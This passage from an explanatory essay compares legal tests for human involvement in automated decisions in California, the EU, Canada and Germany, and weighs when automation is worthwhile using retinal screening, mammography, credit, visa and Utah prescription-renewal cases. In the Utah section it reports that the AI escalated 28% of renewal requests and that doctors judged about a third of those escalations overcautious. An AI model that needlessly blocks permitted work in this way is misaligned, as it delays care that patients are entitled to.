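The law does not define "primarily", so an employer has a reason to say that the software was only one factor. The legislature anticipated this, so in an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber's drivers benefited from a similar demand for evidence.

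The corroboration requirement is weaker, because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded 40 parcels an hour instead of 60. A manager can check the scanner's log, see the figure 40 and treat the recommendation as corroborated, even though a faulty scanner would have produced a faulty log. An earlier version would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text lists personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence but requires none of them.

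Enforcement is fairly limited. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can also award punitive damages and order employers to stop. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases. An earlier version would have let workers themselves sue for damages. The law does not cover hiring, and a union agreement can waive it if the agreement protects workers from management by algorithm.

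Separate rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency cover more kinds of decision, including lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use automated tools for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, people get advance notice, an explanation if they ask and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out.

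SB 947 leaves the privacy rules in force, but the two can differ on whether they cover a dismissal. The privacy rules may not apply if a manager understands the software and studies its output. SB 947 still applies if the employer relied primarily on the software.

### Europe, Canada and Germany: three other tests

Some laws depend less on whether a person took the final step. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or employees' performance. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

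These duties cover tools that advise as well as tools that decide. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the decision. This partly fills the gap that Metikoš criticised. But Article 14 mostly concerns whether people are able to intervene, so a benefits office could formally comply even if its officials never open a file.

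The duties were to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, links the permitted level of automation to the harm a decision could do. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system may decide without a person. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid it by having an official approve each output. However, departments assess their own systems, and at the upper levels an official could still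 approve the system's output without examining it.

German law restricts full automation by the type of decision, regardless of how carefully officials work. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official would have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A fixed permit fee could qualify, but a decision on whether someone deserves an exception could not.

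Section 35a does not restrict advice, so an official with wide discretion may follow a program's advice in every case. It also offers little protection against a bad rule. Robodebt's averaging, for example, left officials no discretion, so only the section's requirement for legal permission might have stopped it.

### One refusal under every test

Suppose a woman with irregular hours applies to the benefits office for housing support. The office's program, trained on old claims, recommends refusing her. An official looks at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "accept" without opening the file. The official has the authority to reject the recommendation, but she and her colleagues accept 996 in every 1,000.

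| Test | Does her click count as a human decision? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because it looks symbolic | The office needs a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably not, because she did not consider the data | The claimant gets the four safeguards, and stricter limits apply if the program used her health records |
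| *Tameside* duty | The duty applies to the office's decision either way | On Huq's view, the office must have made reasonable inquiries into the program's reliability |
| California, SB 947 | The law does not apply to benefit claims | The claimant gets nothing from it |
| California privacy rules | They cover businesses, not a public office | The claimant gets nothing from them |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The duty applies either way | From December 2027, the official must have the training and means to override the program |
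| Canada's directive | At level III or IV she must make the final decision, and a ten-second click meets this in name only | The answer depends mainly on how harmful and reversible the office considers a refusal |
| Germany | Section 35a does not govern social benefits, which have their own rule | The office may automate unless the case gives it a reason to involve an official |

If the office used similar software to dismiss the official for working too slowly, SB 947 would require her manager to corroborate the dismissal rather than simply click "accept". He could still do so using the same records of her speed.

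The result in the EU could also change if the office bought the score from a company. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the company's calculation might itself count as the decision if a bad score nearly always led to a refusal. The claimant could then demand an explanation from the company, even if the official had read her file carefully.

Now suppose the program belongs to the office, and the official reads the file and telephones the woman but still accepts the refusal. Under EU and UK data protection law, the decision is probably the official's own, so the woman loses the special rights against automated decisions. The program is just as likely as before to be wrong about people with irregular hours. In Britain, she could still argue that the office should have found out how often the program makes that mistake.

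## Which decisions can be fully automated

The legal tests mostly depend on whether a person took part in a decision, and they don't settle whether the decision needed one. Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* gives password resets as an example of a low-stakes task, and few people would want an official to approve each one. It also compares two harder tasks. The US Postal Service could reasonably accept a few more missorted letters if automation made sorting much cheaper, but a safety regulator shouldn't make the same trade when looking for dangers on offshore oil rigs.

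### Six conditions

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The right answer can be defined | Otherwise nobody can tell how often the machine is wrong |
| The data can be checked | A sound rule applied to a false record produces a wrong decision |
| Errors show quickly | A fault repeats in every similar case until somebody notices it |
| Harm can be undone | A refund repairs a wrong parking charge, but a late payment may not get a family its home back |
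| Cases resemble those tested | An error rate measured on one group may not hold for another |
| Appeal is cheap | The people affected can catch what the office misses, but only if contesting a decision is worth their while |

A system does not have to meet all six conditions equally well. Email spam filters make many mistakes, but people tolerate them because they can usually find a lost message in the spam folder. With Robodebt, there was a correct legal answer for every fortnight, but the system failed on data and appeals.

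The first condition is often the hardest to meet. Coglianese contrasts reading X-rays to see whether a miner qualifies for black lung benefits with deciding whether an asylum seeker has a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The X-rays provide many similar cases, while each asylum seeker's circumstances may be unique. Germany's ban on automating decisions that involve discretion follows similar reasoning.

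Even a precise goal can be the wrong one. American regulators once set standards for medicine packaging based on how well it kept children out. Adults also struggled to open the packages, and many left them open afterward. A benefits office that measured its program only by wrongful payments could make a similar mistake, because a program that refused everybody would score perfectly.

### When review is worth its cost

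Suppose the machine alone makes errors at rate *e*_M, and human review changes the rate to *e*_R. If each error causes a loss *L* and each review costs *c*, full automation is cheaper when

*e*_M × *L* < *e*_R × *L* + *c*.

With error rates of 3% and 2% and a review that costs $8, the result depends on the size of the loss.

| Loss from one error | Machine alone | With review | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
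| $500 | $15 | $10 + $8 = $18 | Machine |
| $800 | $24 | $16 + $8 = $24 | Equal |
| $5,000 | $150 | $100 + $8 = $108 | Review |

The break-even loss is *c* / (*e*_M − *e*_R), here $8 / 0.01, or $800. This formula applies only if review reduces errors. If it doesn't, as with most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, review costs more than full automation no matter how large the loss. High stakes are therefore a reason to reduce errors, which may or may not require a person. Coglianese goes further and argues that high stakes can make it more important to use a machine, if it is clearly more accurate.

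The comparison treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose that wrongly granting a claim costs $100, wrongly refusing one costs $2,000, and review catches a third of each kind of error. A machine that wrongly grants 2.5% of claims and wrongly refuses 0.5% has an expected loss of $12.50 a claim without review, and about $16.30 with it, including the cost of the review. A second machine with the two rates swapped has an expected loss of $50.50 without review and about $41.70 with it. Review is therefore worthwhile only for the second machine, even though both are wrong on 3% of claims.

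It also matters whose losses the office counts. An office that counts only its own costs leaves out claimants' losses, such as rent they could not pay. An average does not show whether errors fall on people at random or repeatedly on the same group, as they did on irregular earners under Robodebt.

Some people also value being heard. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, has found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a chance to put their side. Review can therefore help even when it corrects no errors. But an office staffed by people does not always give them that chance. Coglianese points out that the alternative to a chatbot may be hours on hold, and that eBay customers whose disputes went through its automated system were more inclined to return than customers who had never had a dispute.

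### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Regular screening finds the damage early, but many patients never go. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina without a doctor. A clinic worker takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

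Michael Abràmoff, founder of the company behind the software, and his colleagues published the pivotal trial in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software caught 173 of these cases and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people.

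An automated test that misses one case in eight may still be useful, because the alternative for many patients is no examination at all. Risa Wolf and colleagues compared the automated test with referral to an eye specialist in a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, published in 2024. Everyone offered the test at their clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred completed an examination. Of the 25 people whose automated test was abnormal, 16 then saw a specialist.

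Combining the two trials gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Of 100 patients with the disease, the software would flag about 87, and about 56 of those would then see a specialist. If only 22 of the 100 saw a specialist directly, even one who missed no cases would find only 22. The trials covered different age groups, so the real figures could differ a good deal. But the software's advantage comes from reaching more people, so it does not have to be better than a doctor.

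Results elsewhere have been less consistent. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven such systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans. The least sensitive system caught 51% of referable cases and the most sensitive caught 86%, so a good trial of one system is weak evidence that another will work. When Google tried its system in Thai clinics, 21% of the first 1,838 images were too poor for it to grade, partly because nurses took photographs in badly lit rooms. Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but the patient may have to travel to see a specialist unnecessarily.

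The two possible results carry different risks. A specialist examines anyone the software refers before treatment starts, so a false alarm mostly wastes time. Nobody checks the patients it clears, so a missed case may go undetected until the next test. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for annual screening to give a second chance to detect it, if the patient comes back.

### One radiologist instead of two

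In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women between 2021 and 2022, software gave each examination in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

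The software therefore decided how many radiologists read each image, but at least one always did. This cut readings by 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group with standard double reading, and the false alarm rate was about the same in both.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that screening has improved, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Counting the interval cancers took two years of follow-up. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the margin the researchers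 had set in advance.

The trial is strong evidence for dropping the second reader when the score is low. It doesn't show what would happen without the first reader, because no woman in the trial got a result from the software alone. The trial also used only one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. A health service with less experienced readers would need its own test, and the results would take about as long.

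### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, under a programme that relaxes certain rules for companies testing new technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service costs $4 and covers about 190 medicines. The patient proves her identity and answers a chatbot's questions about her health, and the system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then renews the prescription or passes her to a doctor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

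Utah planned to remove the doctors in stages. In phase one, a doctor authorises every renewal. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it can move to phase two. Accounts of phase two differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that doctors review the next 1,000 requests in each class after the renewal has gone out, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on 10% of cases, followed by random sampling in phase three.

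The first five months' results were encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these escalations were overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, doctors would therefore question about 65 recommended renewals and receive about 87 escalations they thought unnecessary.

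Doctronic prefers a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each questioned 9% of renewals independently, this method would give 99% agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic.

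Later figures are less favorable. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of an investigation published in October, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two doctors reviewed renewals, and both disagreed with the AI about safety in 13 of them. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's data. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached that number by September.

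Doctors were still reviewing every case seven months into the pilot, so the results so far apply only to a tool that advises doctors. They can't show how patients will fare once doctors stop reviewing cases.

The pilot's weakest point is probably its data. Some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in the public documents that the system can see a patient's test results or doctor's notes. Without test results, it cannot escalate a case because of an abnormal one. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, and compared the system's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor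 may also renew without looking anything up.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the medicines low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Running out of blood pressure tablets can also harm a patient, so a slow renewal is not necessarily the safe choice. But in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello points out that a patient who skips the visit also misses preventive care, such as a check for a problem she hadn't thought to mention.

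The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves patients' legal remedies and requires Doctronic to tell patients how to complain to the state. However, Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration, so patients may find those remedies hard to use.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. In October, before the first pilot had produced any results from running without doctors, the state approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for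 drug management, women's health*). About three months into the first pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

### Credit: half the errors are visible

Lenders have automated decisions for decades, and consumer credit meets several of the conditions well. Repayment is a clear outcome, missed payments appear within months, and the lender bears the loss from a bad loan. Borrowers can dispute mistakes in their credit files, and American law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone.

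Lenders also track overrides more carefully than most public offices do. A low-side override approves an applicant whose score is below the threshold, and a high-side override refuses one whose score is above it. In the 1990s, American bank regulators were already giving guidance on monitoring both.

Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants below the threshold, and the scoring model predicts that 24 of them will default. If only 14 do, the officers probably have information that the model lacks. If 35 do, the bank should stop making these exceptions. High-side overrides, in which officers refuse applicants above the threshold, can't be tested this way because no one can observe what a refused applicant, like a jailed defendant, would have done otherwise.

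A bank can't observe whether the applicants the machine refuses would have repaid, so it may go on turning away good customers for years without noticing. One remedy is to lend small amounts to a random few applicants below the approval threshold and see how many repay. This lets the bank estimate how many of its refusals are wrong, but it will lose money on some of the loans.

*Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, reports a randomised experiment that compared car loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had about 7% fewer defaults. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans, and the algorithm's advantage was in the riskier and more complex ones. These results don't support automating the easy loans and leaving the hard ones to people. However, profit is the lender's measure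 of success, and a borrower might use a different one.

### A machine that can only say yes

An office can also use one-sided automation, in which the machine may grant an application but only a person may refuse it.

Canada's immigration department partly automates its decisions on visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. Software sorts the applications using rules written by officers and patterns from past decisions. If an application looks routine, the software approves the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether she is likely to leave when her visa ends. An officer still checks for criminal or security concerns before issuing the visa. Officers assess all other applications themselves, and the department says the software never refuses anyone or recommends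 a refusal.

Under this arrangement, no applicant can be refused a visa because of a machine's mistake alone, and officers save time on files they would almost certainly have approved.

Whether it is safe to automate only approvals depends on how much harm a wrongful approval does. Canada may admit a visitor who overstays, which burdens the public but is seldom disastrous. A benefits office that wrongly pays a claim may later demand the money back from someone who has spent it. Utah's system also automates only approvals, since the AI either renews a prescription or refers the case to a doctor, but a mistaken renewal could injure the patient.

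The other difficulty is that automating some approvals raises the share of the remaining applications that should be refused. Suppose 1,000 people apply for visas and 800 of them qualify. When officers decide every case, they wrongly refuse 5% of those who qualify, or 40 people. The office then lets software grant 500 applications, 10 of them wrongly. That leaves officers with 310 people who qualify and 190 who don't, so the share who should be refused rises from 20% to 38%.

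If the officers are as careful as before, they wrongly refuse about 16 people, a clear improvement for applicants. But officers know that the software did not approve any of the files they receive, and they see far more bad applications than they used to. If this makes them suspicious enough to refuse 15% of the qualified applicants, they wrongly refuse about 46, more than before the software was introduced, even though the software itself refuses nobody.

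Some extra suspicion is reasonable, because a file from this pile is more likely to be a bad one. It becomes unfair when the software left an application out for reasons that have little to do with its merits, such as few past approvals from the applicant's country. Britain's Home Office used a tool to sort visa applicants into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officers made the decisions, but campaigners argued that red applicants faced more scrutiny and more refusals, and that those refusals then helped to justify the red rating. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court heard their challenge.

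An office could mix some routine files into the officers' pile without marking them. Officers would then have less reason to assume that every file there is suspect, and they would also check some of the software's approvals. In the example, adding 100 of the 500 routine files would lower the share of bad applications in the pile only from 38% to 32%, and the officers would see about two of the software's ten wrongful grants. To bring the share back to 20%, the office would have to return all 500 files and give up the time it had saved.
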